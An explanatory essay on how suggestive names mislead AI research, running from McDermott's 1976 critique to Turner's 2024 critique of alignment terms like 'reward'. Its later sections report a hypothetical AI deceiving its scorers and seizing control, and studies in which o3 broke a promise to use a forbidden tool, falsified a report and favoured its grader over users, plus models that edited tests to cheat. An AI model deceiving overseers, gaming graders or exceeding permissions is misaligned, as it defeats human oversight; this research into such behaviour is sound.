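# Wishful mnemonics and suggestive names: McDermott's 1976 critique of AI and Turner's 2024 critique of AI alignment

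## McDermott's 1976 complaint about names in AI programs

A wishful mnemonic is a name for part of a computer program that expresses what the programmer hopes the part does, before anyone has shown that it does. The AI researcher Drew McDermott coined the term in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), a short and deliberately rude paper about McDermott's own field. Its main examples were labels such as UNDERSTAND and GOAL. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell revived the term for modern AI in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). In *Dreams of AI alignment* (2024), the researcher Alex Turner drew on McDermott's paper to make a similar charge against AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Turner objects to words such as "reward", "agent" and "optimizer". If Turner is right, part of the case for worrying about dangerous AI rests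 on the everyday meanings of technical terms, and one can check this by removing the terms and seeing how much of the case is left.

### A field on the defensive

McDermott published the paper a year before finishing his doctorate at MIT, and later became a professor at Yale. It appeared on pages 4 to 9 of *SIGART Newsletter, Volume 57* (April 1976), the bulletin of the Association for Computing Machinery's special interest group on AI. John Haugeland reprinted it in the 1981 anthology *Mind Design*, which brought it to philosophers as well as programmers.

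By then AI had well-known critics. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had attacked it in the 1960s in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) recounts that Dreyfus saw a recurring pattern of "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties", and thought that work on translation, game playing, pattern recognition and problem solving was already stagnating. In Britain, the Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI funding and wanted a general view of the field. The mathematician James Lighthill supplied one in *Part I Artificial Intelligence* (1972), which has a ten-page section headed "Past Disappointments". An incoming chairman of SIGART told members that AI had come under critical review, "most notably by Sir James Lighthill", and proposed to use the group as a forum for examining the field.

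McDermott's paper, a critique of AI by an insider, begins by conceding that the field had never been more than barely respectable, which also put it "on the border of crackpottery". McDermott wrote that AI researchers claimed the dignity of science in public but were privately proud of exploring weird ideas. He thought they were right to be proud, since he saw no other way to make progress. But according to Jocelyn Paine's 2009 summary of the paper in the programming magazine *Dr. Dobb's*, this need for weird ideas had combined with hacker culture to cripple the field's self-discipline.

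Paine lists three habits that McDermott ridiculed and also confessed to. The first is using wishful mnemonics. The second is assuming that all would be well if a program's modules could communicate in natural language. The third is finding the faults in version I of a program and then acting as if that amounted to having written version II, which discourages anyone else from writing it.

### Why UNDERSTAND begs the question

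McDermott's argument about names starts from programmers' usual practice of naming a piece of code after its purpose, which he called "liberating and enlightening" in the passage that Turner reprints. The structured programming movement of the period had turned this practice into a method, in which programmers first wrote the whole program in terms of purposes and then chose among the many possible ways of carrying out each one.

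A programmer writing a payroll program can put SORT-BY-SURNAME at the top level before choosing a sorting method. The name is harmless because everyone agrees on what a sorted list is, several known methods produce one, and anyone can quickly check the output, so a broken routine would soon be noticed despite its name.

McDermott pointed out that a researcher writing a program that is supposed to understand English hopes to come closer than anyone before to doing this for the first time, rather than having found a better way to do a well-understood task. So there is no agreed account of what the code must achieve, no stock of methods known to work, and no quick way to check that it works. A researcher who nevertheless labels the main loop UNDERSTAND "is (until proven innocent) merely begging the question".

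Begging the question means assuming what one is supposed to prove, which here is that running this loop amounts to understanding, or to some part of it. A reader who sees the line UNDERSTAND(SENTENCE) in the listing takes in that conclusion before seeing any reason for it. McDermott wrote that such a researcher "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself", and enrage many others.

McDermott had two remedies. The first is to name the loop G0034, which looks like a label that the programming language Lisp generates automatically when a program needs a fresh symbol. The researcher should then try to convince somebody that G0034 carries out some part of understanding. This works as a test because the program does exactly what it did before, provided the programmer replaces the old name everywhere, so any evidence from its behavior remains. If the claim that the program understands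 now seems much weaker, it was relying on the old name.

But a neutral name also hides what the programmer does know about the code. The second remedy is to name the loop for its intrinsic properties, meaning the operation it performs. McDermott's example was NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER. Such a program might store concepts as points in a network, start from two words in a sentence, and follow links outward from both until the two searches meet. Understanding may consist in finding that meeting point. This is a real theory, and the long name makes it explicit enough to dispute. Under the old name, the theory becomes "UNDERSTAND understands", which is uninformative and impossible to dispute.

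McDermott's argument is about who bears the burden of proof, and it leaves open whether a program could understand anything. Paine's summary makes the stronger claim that the program will never do what the grand name suggests, or at least not as a human does. McDermott's words do not require that. His phrase "until proven innocent" allows for such proof, and a researcher who can show that G0034 does some part of understanding has fully met the challenge. Finding a loaded word in a claim removes a bad reason for believing the claim but gives no reason to believe the opposite.

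### GOAL, CONTEXTS and IS-A

The word GOAL could mislead programmers in the same way. In AI programming languages of the time, a GOAL statement told the system, roughly, to look for a stored fact that matched a pattern and, if it found none, to try procedures that might establish one. This was useful, but McDermott wrote that when you type the word, "you can just feel the enormous power at your fingertips", and that feeling is an illusion. The statement doesn't care about the outcome, notice when circumstances change or think up new approaches, as a person with a goal does.

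The language Conniver had what McDermott called "glaring wishful primitives" of its own, a primitive being a basic operation or structure that a language provides. Conniver allowed a program to keep multiple databases, such as one set of facts about a table of blocks as it stands and another about the same table after an imagined move. These databases were called CONTEXTS. McDermott thought the name "dumb" because it implies that understanding a sentence in context is easy in such a system. The context of a sentence includes what the speaker said earlier, what both parties know and why they are talking, none of which a second copy of a database supplies.

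McDermott spent the most effort on the example of IS-A, which gets three pages by Paine's count. IS-A is a type of link in a semantic network, which stores knowledge as nodes joined by labeled links. An invented network might contain two links, FIDO IS-A DOG and DOG IS-A MAMMAL, and attach the property "warm-blooded" to MAMMAL. A short routine climbs the links from FIDO, collects the properties it meets and reports that Fido is warm-blooded. Programmers call this inheritance. It is a respectable form of inference, and John Sowa's survey *Semantic Networks* treats it as a special case of Aristotle's syllogisms.

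Someone might add DOG IS-A SPECIES, which reads well in English, and attach the property "has many members" to SPECIES. The routine would then follow the links from FIDO to DOG to SPECIES and infer that Fido has many members.

The routine works correctly, but the programmer has used "is a" for three different relations: Fido belongs to the class of dogs, the class of dogs lies inside the class of mammals, and the class of dogs is an item in a list of species. An individual dog should inherit properties through the first two relations but not through the third. Logicians have long distinguished categories from individuals (Sowa credits Aristotle, Porphyry and the medievals), so the programmer could have avoided the mistake. If the label had been L17, the programmer would have had to write down what it meant before using it a third time. IS-A seems to need no definition, since every English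 speaker already knows what "is a" means.

Later work on these networks supports the complaint. Ronald Brachman's *What is-a is and isn't* (1983) catalogued the common interpretations of the link and found differences between systems that looked very similar. Brachman advised breaking IS-A into its component meanings and building new representation languages out of those. This is essentially McDermott's second remedy, reached through a technical analysis without McDermott's humor.

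### Words that people spoil

McDermott also warned that tampering with words can do lasting damage to a science. His example was behaviorism, the school of psychology that tried to explain what animals and people do by observable stimuli and responses, without appeal to inner mental states. He wrote that the behaviorists had ruined the words "behavior", "response" and especially "learning", and now lived in a dream world, "internally consistent but lost to science". This danger differs slightly from the one with UNDERSTAND. A behaviorist could define "learning" precisely, but such a definition can cover much less than the ordinary word does, and people who keep using the word may come to believe that they have explained everything it ordinarily covers.

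McDermott's other warning was about money. If researchers had described "mechanical translation" as "word-by-word text manipulation", he suggested, they "might still be getting government money". The idea is that sponsors eventually hold work to the standard set by its name. This is weak evidence, because sponsors might never have paid for word-by-word text manipulation, in which case the grand name brought the field some years of extra funding. In general, McDermott argued from examples and ridicule, and did not measure how often names had misled people.

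Although the paper mocks AI research, McDermott closed by saying that other fields would turn out to have equally bad faults and that most AI workers were responsible people. He then added that "to say anything good about anyone is beyond the scope of this paper".

Phil Agre, who had tried to reform AI from within, offered an explanation in 1997 for why responsible people keep using such names. The blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023) connects his explanation with McDermott's complaint. Agre argued that, in practice, the purpose of AI is to build systems "whose operation can be narrated using intentional vocabulary", meaning words such as reasoning, planning and choosing. Builders find the question of whether a system really reasons annoying and irrelevant. They care about whether they can define "reasoning" formally enough to build something that fits the story. Agre did not think this was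 conscious deception, but he thought it caused two problems. Methods look more widely applicable than they are, because the story hides unreasonable assumptions that designers have made without noticing. Designers also find it hard to conceive of alternatives to the methods they already have. The second problem goes beyond McDermott's complaint, and it suggests that renaming one loop will not achieve much in a field where a program counts as AI only if someone can describe it in intentional vocabulary.

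### From written programs to trained models

Programmers had typed everything that McDermott criticized. Someone wrote the UNDERSTAND loop, chose its name and could read it line by line. For today's leading AI systems, engineers instead write a fairly short program that sets up a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behavior depends on its parameters, which can number in the billions. A training process then adjusts the parameters step by step until the network, now called the trained model, does well on some measure. The parameters have no labels, so there is no main loop to name UNDERSTAND. People now use loaded words mostly for the training process or for the trained model as a whole.

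Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model acts, something scores its actions, and an algorithm changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring actions more likely. The score is called the reward. The policy is the rule, held in the parameters, that gives the probability of each action in each situation.

A very small case shows how they fit together. Suppose a model has two possible actions, A and B, and one parameter, θ, with the probability of A equal to 1/(1 + e^−θ). At the start θ is 0, so the policy picks each action half the time. The model happens to pick A. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the algorithm then changes θ by

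step size × reward × (rate at which the logarithm of A's probability rises with θ).

At θ = 0 that rate is 0.5. With a step size of 1 and a reward of 1, θ rises to 0.5 and the probability of A rises from 50% to about 62%. A reward of 3 would have raised the probability to about 82%, and a reward of −1 would have lowered it to about 38%. The sign of the reward determines the direction of the change, and its magnitude helps determine the size. The update uses the reward after the model has acted, and this model never receives the reward as an input.

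The difference between writing a program and training a model also affects McDermott's remedies. Anyone can still replace a loaded word with a neutral one. But the programmer who named NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER knew what the loop did from writing it. Nobody wrote the corresponding part of a trained model, so a researcher must find out by experiment what that part does before giving it an equally accurate name.

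## How Turner says names mislead in AI alignment

*Dreams of AI alignment* appeared on LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of alignment takes place. Turner is a research scientist at Google DeepMind who wrote a doctoral thesis on the theory of reinforcement learning. The post reprints McDermott's passages on UNDERSTAND and GOAL, then lists about twenty words and phrases common in alignment research, many with a short note on what they wrongly suggest. Turner admits to making the same mistakes.

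The post's other acknowledged source is *Dreams of AI Design* (2008) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky argued that an AI design has to explain mental abilities in terms of parts that lack them, and that many designs only appear to do so. His example was Aristotle, who believed that the brain cools the blood and that people are contemplative because their brains are large. An engineer who used this theory to build a contemplative machine would cool the computer. The theory draws an arrow from a box labeled "cold blood" to a box labeled "contemplativeness", but doesn't explain what is inside the second box. The theorist can therefore predict what a contemplative machine will do only by imagining being contemplative, which Yudkowsky called empathic inference.

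Yudkowsky thought that writing "lots of neurons" in the first box and "emergence" on the arrow was no better. A commenter in *Seq Rerun Dreams of AI Design*, a later thread about the post, objected that naming what something emerges from does at least narrow the question. Yudkowsky's standard was higher, and Judea Pearl's work on conditional independence meets it. Pearl's work explains why you stop believing there is a burglar if your burglar alarm goes off and you then learn that there has been a small earthquake. It does so in terms that a programmer can implement, without asking anyone to imagine being suspicious.

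Empathic inference plausibly explains how the words on Turner's list mislead people. People who hear that a model receives a reward may predict its behavior by imagining that someone has offered them one. But a commenter who writes as mesaoptimizer pointed out that Yudkowsky's essay is about a different mistake. Yudkowsky was criticizing symbols that don't refer to anything, such as a Lisp token labeled "apple" in a program that has no other contact with apples. "Reward" and "optimization pressure" do refer to something, a procedure for changing parameters. The mistake with these words is equivocation, in which someone establishes a claim about the procedure and then draws a conclusion from the everyday sense of the word. This may be why, as Turner complains, people who had read Yudkowsky's essay made the mistake anyway.

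### From a score to a desire

Reinforcement learning supplies much of the list, and several entries depend on "reward". In symbols, the update from the earlier two-action example is

θ ← θ + α · R · ∇log π(a)

where α is the step size, R the reward and ∇log π(a) the rate at which the logarithm of the chosen action's probability rises with θ.

With a step size of 0.4, a reward of 1 for the first action raises its probability from 0.50 to about 0.55, and a reward of 2 raises it to about 0.60. Doubling the step size to 0.8 and keeping the reward at 1 has the same effect as doubling the reward. The reward R only multiplies the change, just as the step size α does, so its role in the update gives no more reason to think that a model wants reward than that it wants a larger step size.

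This comparison only goes so far, because rewards can differ between actions and the step size doesn't. Call the two rewards R₁ and R₂, and the probability of the first action p. Taking the first action changes θ by α·R₁·(1 − p), and taking the second changes it by −α·R₂·p. Weighting each change by how often it happens gives an average of

α · p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₂).

The model's expected reward is p·R₁ + (1 − p)·R₂. As θ increases, it rises at the rate p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₂), the same expression without α. So the average update moves θ in whichever direction raises expected reward. A textbook can fairly describe reinforcement learning as a way of maximizing reward, provided it means that the training procedure does the maximizing. Turner's list includes the common statement that the purpose of reinforcement learning is "to train an agent to maximize expected reward over time". A reader can easily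 take this to mean that the trained model does the maximizing, and "expected" may also suggest that the model is expecting something.

The formula doesn't specify what happens inside the model when it chooses an action. In a real network, the update changes each of many parameters according to how that parameter affects the probability of the chosen action. If a robot picks up trash because some of its parameters respond to the sight of trash, a positive reward will tend to strengthen that response. If it instead picks up trash because it has worked out that somebody will score this highly, the reward will tend to strengthen that reasoning. The two robots can behave identically and collect the same rewards throughout training. A model may therefore learn to pursue reward, but the formula does not imply that it must.

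Related words can cause the same confusion between what an AI is scored on and what it wants. People say that AIs "are incentivized to" do whatever scores well. But an incentive works on someone who knows about it and wants it before acting, whereas reward comes after the action and changes the model. Turner writes that "reward optimizes the AI, but AI probably won't optimize the reward".

The "value function" estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation. Many algorithms use it only to make the updates less noisy, and engineers can discard it when training ends, so it would be a strange place to look for what the model values. (Some game-playing programs do consult a value function while choosing moves, and for them the everyday reading is closer to the truth.)

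The "discount rate" makes later rewards count for less in training. At a rate of 0.9 per step, a reward ten steps away counts for about 0.35 of an immediate one. Inferring that the trained model will care about the future at the same rate requires several assumptions, which Turner's gloss lists: that the model grades plans internally, that it uses only one function to do so, that this function adds up scores over time steps, that each score depends only on the current state, and that the function includes the training multiplier. Any of these might be true of some model, but the word "discount" is no evidence for them.

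### Why a trained model might not want reward

Turner had argued this point about reward at greater length in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). The essay calls a model a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. Turner's main claim was that reinforcement learning will probably not produce models whose primary aim is reward. Turner also argued that reward, unlike a utility function, doesn't express how good an outcome is, and that designers should think of it as a schedule for strengthening some behaviors over others.

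In Turner's main example, a trainer presses a reward button each time a robot puts trash in a can. Turner proposed to "strip away the suggestive word" and call the reward a "cognition-updater". It is easier to imagine a robot seizing a reward button than seizing a button whose effect is to make it press the button more often. According to Turner, the updates so far have strengthened the robot's trash-related computations, and the robot has never acted in order to get an update. If the robot is clever enough to understand the button, it will also see that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that no longer puts trash away, which is a reason to leave the button alone.

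"Cognition-updater" is also a loaded name. The formula changes parameters, and calling the result cognition assumes the network is thinking, which McDermott would have asked Turner to show. Turner acknowledged that describing parameter changes in English is risky. But the argument needs more than the new name, because the answer to a question may be yes even if the question sounds odd in neutral terms.

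Turner also answered two arguments for expecting reward optimizers. One relies on theorems guaranteeing that certain algorithms will eventually find the policy with the highest reward. Turner replied that such a guarantee would let a learning algorithm force you to become a drug addict if drugs on the other side of the world were rewarding enough. The guarantee fails in practice because it requires a system to try every action at least once, and a real system that did so would soon destroy itself.

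The other argument is that training selects for high reward and so will produce models that aim at reward. Turner's counterexample was evolution, which selected for passing on genes but produced people who mostly care about other things. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever accompanies it. If a model gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favors reaching the goal and reaching red objects as strongly as it favors getting reward. This is a good reply to the claim that selection alone is enough to show that models will aim at reward. It doesn't show that the model will learn to care about the goal, since training on those cases alone can't distinguish caring about the goal from caring about red objects or reward.

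The essay gives a weaker argument for why reward-seeking (choosing actions because one expects the grader to score them well) should be less likely than the alternatives. Turner asked why a robot would connect its work with reward any sooner than with the blue wall of the room where it works. One answer is that wall colors vary from task to task, while reward accompanies success in all of them. Turner partly conceded this, writing that many different tasks might each reinforce thinking about reward. Turner also accepted that some people care about reward for its own sake, and that trained models may do so as a secondary motive.

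The most important gap concerned language models, which learn from a vast body of text before any reinforcement learning begins. That text includes discussions of reward and of AI systems that pursue it, so the models may already have thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning could strengthen. Turner wrote in 2022 that this was a case "which I have not yet tried to analyze", and accepted in 2025 that early training might well reinforce such thoughts. In 2023, Turner also narrowed the essay's scope to methods that adjust a policy directly, without learning a model of the environment to plan with.

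The robot could be dangerous even if it doesn't seek reward. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, remarked that the robot might want control of the button anyway, to stop anyone from changing its values in ways it wouldn't endorse. This argument for expecting the robot to seek power doesn't rely on any connotation of "reward".

### Agents, optimal policies and schemers

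Other entries suggest what kind of thing training has produced. Researchers conventionally call anything trained by reinforcement learning an "agent", and Turner objects that the word implies a will. "Objective" can mean either the measure that training pushes up or down or something that controls the model's choices. *Two notions of a goal*, a LessWrong post that discusses Turner's argument about reward, similarly separates success metrics from target states. A system that stops learning before people use it still chooses actions afterward. In people, learning and choosing happen together, which may help explain why one word so easily covers both.

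A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, called its "mesa-objective." The separate term makes clear that this goal may differ from the measure used in training, whereas "objective" encourages readers to confuse the two. But "mesa-objective" also suggests that the model contains a single goal with the same form as a training measure, which is a substantial claim about the model's internals.

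Some of these words can be justified. A commenter on Turner's post observed that people already build AI agents that pursue goals in the ordinary sense, where the goals are instructions in plain language. Another reply distinguished the easily defended claim that AIs will act autonomously to achieve certain tasks from the much stronger claim that they will have the specific internal structure described by classic alignment theory. The word "agent" is used for both claims, so evidence for the weaker one can seem to support the stronger one.

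The list also includes "LLMs are predictors." Engineers train large language models (LLMs) to predict text, but Turner objects when people argue from this that such a model only predicts human values and doesn't act on them. The training task alone can't establish that conclusion, or the more comforting one that a mere predictor is harmless.

The word "optimal" is praise in everyday use, but in reinforcement learning an optimal policy is one that no other policy beats on expected total reward. If the reward is badly chosen, an optimal policy may be terrible. The word also makes it easy to forget that training may never produce an optimal policy. In the discussion, Turner noted that a network can settle where small changes bring no improvement, even though much better settings exist. Turner similarly thinks that calling the training process an "outer optimizer" suggests that more optimization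 is better, even when it makes the network worse at handling new cases. Another commenter complained that the word "optimization" hides basic questions, such as what feedback loop raises the quantity being optimized, when that loop operates and what else it changes.

Imagery can also mislead. A "shoggoth" is a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, and a popular cartoon shows a language model as one wearing a smiling mask. "Schemers", "saints" and "sycophants" are labels for models that behave well in training for different reasons: the schemer is biding its time, the saint means well and the sycophant wants approval. Turner mocked amateur debates about whether schemers are "simpler" than saints and so more likely to result from training. A research field already studies which solutions networks tend to find, and some of the debaters seemed unaware of it. A disposition can look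 simple because a single English word names it, even if the network that produces it would have to be complicated.

The list was meant as practice in spotting possible mistakes before they occur, so a word on it hasn't necessarily misled anyone. When a reader asked about the hint of inner consciousness in "agent", Turner replied that the hint exists but that he hadn't claimed in the post that it had damaged anyone's reasoning about alignment.

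### Two claims in one post

Turner also makes a much larger claim in the post, that "a lot of the case for AI accident risk" comes down to "subtle word games". This doesn't follow from the list, because a word may distort people's thinking even if the best arguments for danger don't depend on it.

The researcher Ryan Greenblatt made this objection in the discussion under *Dreams of AI alignment*. Greenblatt thought the relevant people broadly agreed that the terms were suggestive and that this was bad, but disputed whether the case for risk depended on them. Greenblatt did not consider bad terminology much evidence that it did. Turner answered, "I wasn't meaning to support that claim via this essay", and described it as a separate belief. But Turner did hold it, and said that a substantial part of a well-known argument by Ajeya Cotra hinges on word games.

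Turner later published a revised version of the post on a personal website, without the sentence about word games or the passages about having lost trust in the alignment community. The revised post covers only how words distort thinking, the claim Turner had said the original was meant to support. Turner also added two entries to the list: "reasoning" models, which are language models that write out long intermediate steps before answering, and "hallucination", the usual word for a model's confident falsehoods.

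### What carries over from McDermott

Turner adopts McDermott's central point about begging the question. McDermott's renaming test can also be applied to an argument instead of a program, since the update formula stays the same whatever people call R.

But the names McDermott criticized made programs look more capable than they were, while most of the names Turner criticizes make trained models look more dangerous. This difference affects who gets the benefit of the doubt. A researcher who called a loop UNDERSTAND was claiming an achievement and could reasonably be asked to demonstrate it. Someone who warns that a future model may seek power is describing a hazard, and people often take precautions against hazards nobody has demonstrated. The contrast isn't complete, since "attention", "learning" and the newly added "reasoning" make machines look more capable, much as UNDERSTAND did.

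Another difference is that "reward" has an exact definition, while UNDERSTAND had no agreed one. "Reward" misleads people when they move from that definition to the everyday meaning. In this respect it is closer to IS-A, or to the behaviorists' "learning", than to UNDERSTAND, McDermott's most famous example.

McDermott was addressing programmers who had chosen the names themselves, but one commenter told Turner that the suggestive names in alignment had come from mainstream AI research, and that LessWrong's failure was mostly in accepting them uncritically. That is true of "reward", "agent" and "optimal", though alignment writers coined "mesa-objective" themselves.

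In McDermott's 1976 example, changing the name UNDERSTAND to G0034 had no effect on what the program did. Language models, however, learn from text that includes writing about AI, so a widespread story about reward-hungry machines might influence how later models behave. Turner calls this possibility "self-fulfilling misalignment" and has urged people to use that phrase instead of "hyperstition", a fun name that doesn't convey its meaning to a new listener. Turner finds the same fault with the name "shard theory", an account Turner helped develop of how trained models come to have goals.

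## Whether arguments for AI risk survive without the names

McDermott's renaming test is one way to check Turner's larger claim that much of the case for AI accident risk comes down to word games. Commenters on *Dreams of AI alignment* debated two good candidates for the test, a 2022 argument by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that uses the word "reward" heavily and the older worry that advanced AIs will be "goal-directed optimizers".

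### Cotra's argument, with and without "reward"

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, Cotra imagined a company, Magma, that trains a model named Alex on a wide range of tasks while people score its work. Cotra assumed that companies race to build the most powerful models they can, that this kind of training can produce a model able to do scientific research by itself, and that safety work consists mainly of correcting whatever bad behavior people notice day to day.

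On these assumptions, Alex learns a great deal about the world, including how its training works and the preferences of the people who score its answers. Those people make mistakes, so an answer that deceives them sometimes scores higher than an honest one. Training therefore favors a model that does whatever will score best, which Cotra called playing the training game. Penalizing the lies that people catch may only teach Alex to avoid getting caught. Magma then sets many copies of Alex to work on research, and progress soon becomes too fast for people to follow or control. At that point, Cotra wrote, "an uprising or coup eventually seems to be the reward-maximizing move", since the copies could secure high scores for themselves and nobody could correct them. Cotra argued that even an Alex that doesn't care about reward would probably seize control, because control helps with most other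 goals.

Greenblatt offered Cotra's argument as a case for risk that might be mistaken in several ways, none of which had much to do with word usage. Turner replied that Cotra relies on the word "reward" when reasoning about how Alex will behave in new situations. Without the word, Turner thought, it is harder "to justify privileging specific hypotheses" about which long-term goals Alex will pursue. Greenblatt answered that Cotra had been reasonably careful, and that the argument would still work if "reward" were replaced with "thing that resulted in reinforcement". He conceded that the word might make the argument look stronger than it is.

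It helps to write out the central step both ways. With the word, it goes roughly like this:

> Training teaches Alex to maximize reward. Once people can no longer stop Alex, seizing control brings the most reward, so Alex will seize control.

Without the word, it gets longer:

> Training strengthens whatever in Alex led to high-scoring actions. Alex therefore comes to choose actions, even in new situations, to bring about something that went along with high scores. Once people can no longer stop Alex, seizing control brings about more of it. So Alex will seize control.

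Greenblatt is right that an argument remains. But the second version has a gap after its first sentence. The phrase "maximize reward" had hidden this gap by describing the training procedure and the trained model in the same words. Alex might instead have learned a large collection of habits, each useful on some kind of task, with no common aim. If there is a common aim, "something that went along with high scores" could be the recorded number, the scorers' approval, finished tasks or actual helpfulness. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Alex would care about a number in a data center. An Alex that cared about helping people in the way they intended would have little reason to revolt.

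So Turner is right that "reward" makes one guess look more natural than the alternatives. This weakens Cotra's argument less than it might seem, because the argument needs only that most of the plausible guesses lead to takeover. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, makes a similar point about the literature since: anyone who focuses on AIs that care about reward in particular will miss nearby motivations that are at least comparably plausible and that carry different risks. A classic reward-seeker wants a high score on the current episode, the stretch of activity that gets scored together, so it has no obvious reason to spend months preparing a coup whose benefits arrive after the episode ends. A model that wants its scores to stay high indefinitely does have a reason to prepare one.

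The rewritten argument therefore needs evidence that training produces models that act for the sake of their scores or something close to them, and that they do so beyond the task at hand. There was little evidence either way on the first point in 2022, but there is some now.

### What o3 did when its grader and its users disagreed

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research studied OpenAI's language model o3. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behavior. A grader is whatever scores or checks the model's work, in training or afterward. They cite Turner's 2022 essay for the point that a model can reliably earn high reward without representing reward. A high score is therefore no evidence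 of reward-seeking under their definition.

A model that does what its grader prefers often behaves the same in training as one that does what its developers intended, so the researchers taught two copies of a model opposite things about what graders and users prefer. They trained one copy on thousands of invented news articles, memos and academic papers in which the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another. For example, the grader might prefer list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. They trained the other copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents never showed a model acting on these preferences, so neither copy had examples of that behavior to imitate.

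The measure of reward-seeking is then

(rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them and users don't) − (rate of comprehensions when users want them and the grader doesn't).

If the first copy uses comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favor. A model that ignores both parties scores zero, and one that favors users scores below zero. An earlier design that gave the model only one party's preference had failed. When a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership was told that an EU law required comprehensions, it reasoned that the leadership must endorse the law and started writing comprehensions.

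The researchers applied the method to four versions of o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favor grew from the early to the late versions, whether the opposing party was users, OpenAI's leadership or the invented EU law. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two of those opposing parties against each other. This is evidence against the explanation that the model had simply become better at absorbing documents, which should have changed the gap for every pairing. But of the four tests that the researchers used throughout the study, only two showed a clear rise against every opposing party. The other two showed a smaller and more doubtful rise.

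They then tested behavior with higher stakes than coding style. In one test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and can finish its task only by breaking the promise. When the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leadership that wants honesty, the late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time. When those preferences were swapped, it did so 9% of the time. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. A second test, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a regulatory report, also showed a small gap early in training and a large one late.

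"Belief", "promise" and "reward-seeking" are loaded words too, so this result should have to pass the same test as Cotra's argument. In neutral terms, two copies of a network, trained on documents with opposite content, used a forbidden tool in 87% and 9% of runs, and the difference was much smaller for a network taken from earlier in the same training run. That is still a striking result, but the neutral version leaves out the explanation that the networks represent a grader and act on that representation. The comparison with the other parties supports this explanation, as do some of the model's written reasoning steps. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers' shorter account, describes a late version that was asked for a random odd number and also given a stray block of data suggesting that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that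 it should output an even number and answered 4. The researchers picked this example for its clarity, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

They also checked the method on models whose leanings they already knew. On short Python problems, it correctly identified whom each of three models had been trained to please. On three other tests, it wrongly showed the user-pleasing model leaning slightly toward the grader, which they attribute to weak training of that model. Redwood Research supplied two models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. The average gap on comprehensions was 86 points for the one built on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original model, and 15 points for the one built on Kimi K2.5, compared with 2 for the original.

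The main weakness is that the trend comes from a single training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. At least one attempt to reproduce it has failed. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a course project, vigji (2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo may not be a reward-seeker. But Højmark and colleagues had warned that the method worked only after many rounds of adjustment, and that on a new model nobody could tell a true negative from a poor set-up. The failure is a reason not to generalize from o3 to all models, but it is only weak evidence against the finding about o3.

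### Why varied training might favor reward-seeking

Recent theory gives a fuller answer to Turner's question about reward and the blue wall. Suppose a fraction p of a model's attempts show some trait, such as reasoning about the grader. The Price equation, which biologists use to describe how traits spread under selection, implies that the trait's frequency changes roughly in proportion to

p(1 − p) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it),

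the same product that appeared in the two-action example of reinforcement learning. If half the attempts show the trait and it accompanies 0.2 more reward, the product is 0.05. If one attempt in a hundred shows it, the product is about 0.002. If none do, it is zero, however useful the trait would have been.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on small language models, using traits that correlated to varying degrees with the quality being rewarded. The equation matched the results very well. Traits that correlated positively with reward became more common, those that correlated negatively became less common, and a trait that appeared in no output could not change in frequency. This supports Turner's view that training can strengthen only what a model already does, and that selection favors whatever happens to accompany success. Those who argue for AI risk can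 also use the result, because p is probably not zero for language models, which have already been trained on text about rewards.

Varied training matters because a habit that works on only one kind of task is strengthened only on that kind. If 1,000 updates are spread evenly over ten kinds of task, a habit specific to one kind can be strengthened in about 100 of them, while working out what the grader rewards could be strengthened in all 1,000. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, provides a general framework for measuring such pressures. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis from a toy model, in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the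 training is varied enough. When initial rarity and variety are plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary between the cases where reward-seeking dominates and those where it doesn't is roughly a straight line.

This seems a good reason to expect general strategies to beat narrow habits, but reward-seeking isn't the only general strategy. Trying to do what the user meant also works on nearly every task. Training on varied tasks doesn't by itself favor either strategy, since both earn the same reward wherever the grader scores what the user wanted. Reward-seeking earns more reward on tasks with faulty graders. So the worrying prediction, that training will favor reward-seeking, depends on how often graders are wrong, which developers can partly control.

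### What becomes of Turner's forecast

"AI probably won't optimize the reward" contained a forecast and a warning about the word "reward". The warning holds up well. Nobody could tell from the word's meaning how o3 would behave, and researchers learned that by experiment.

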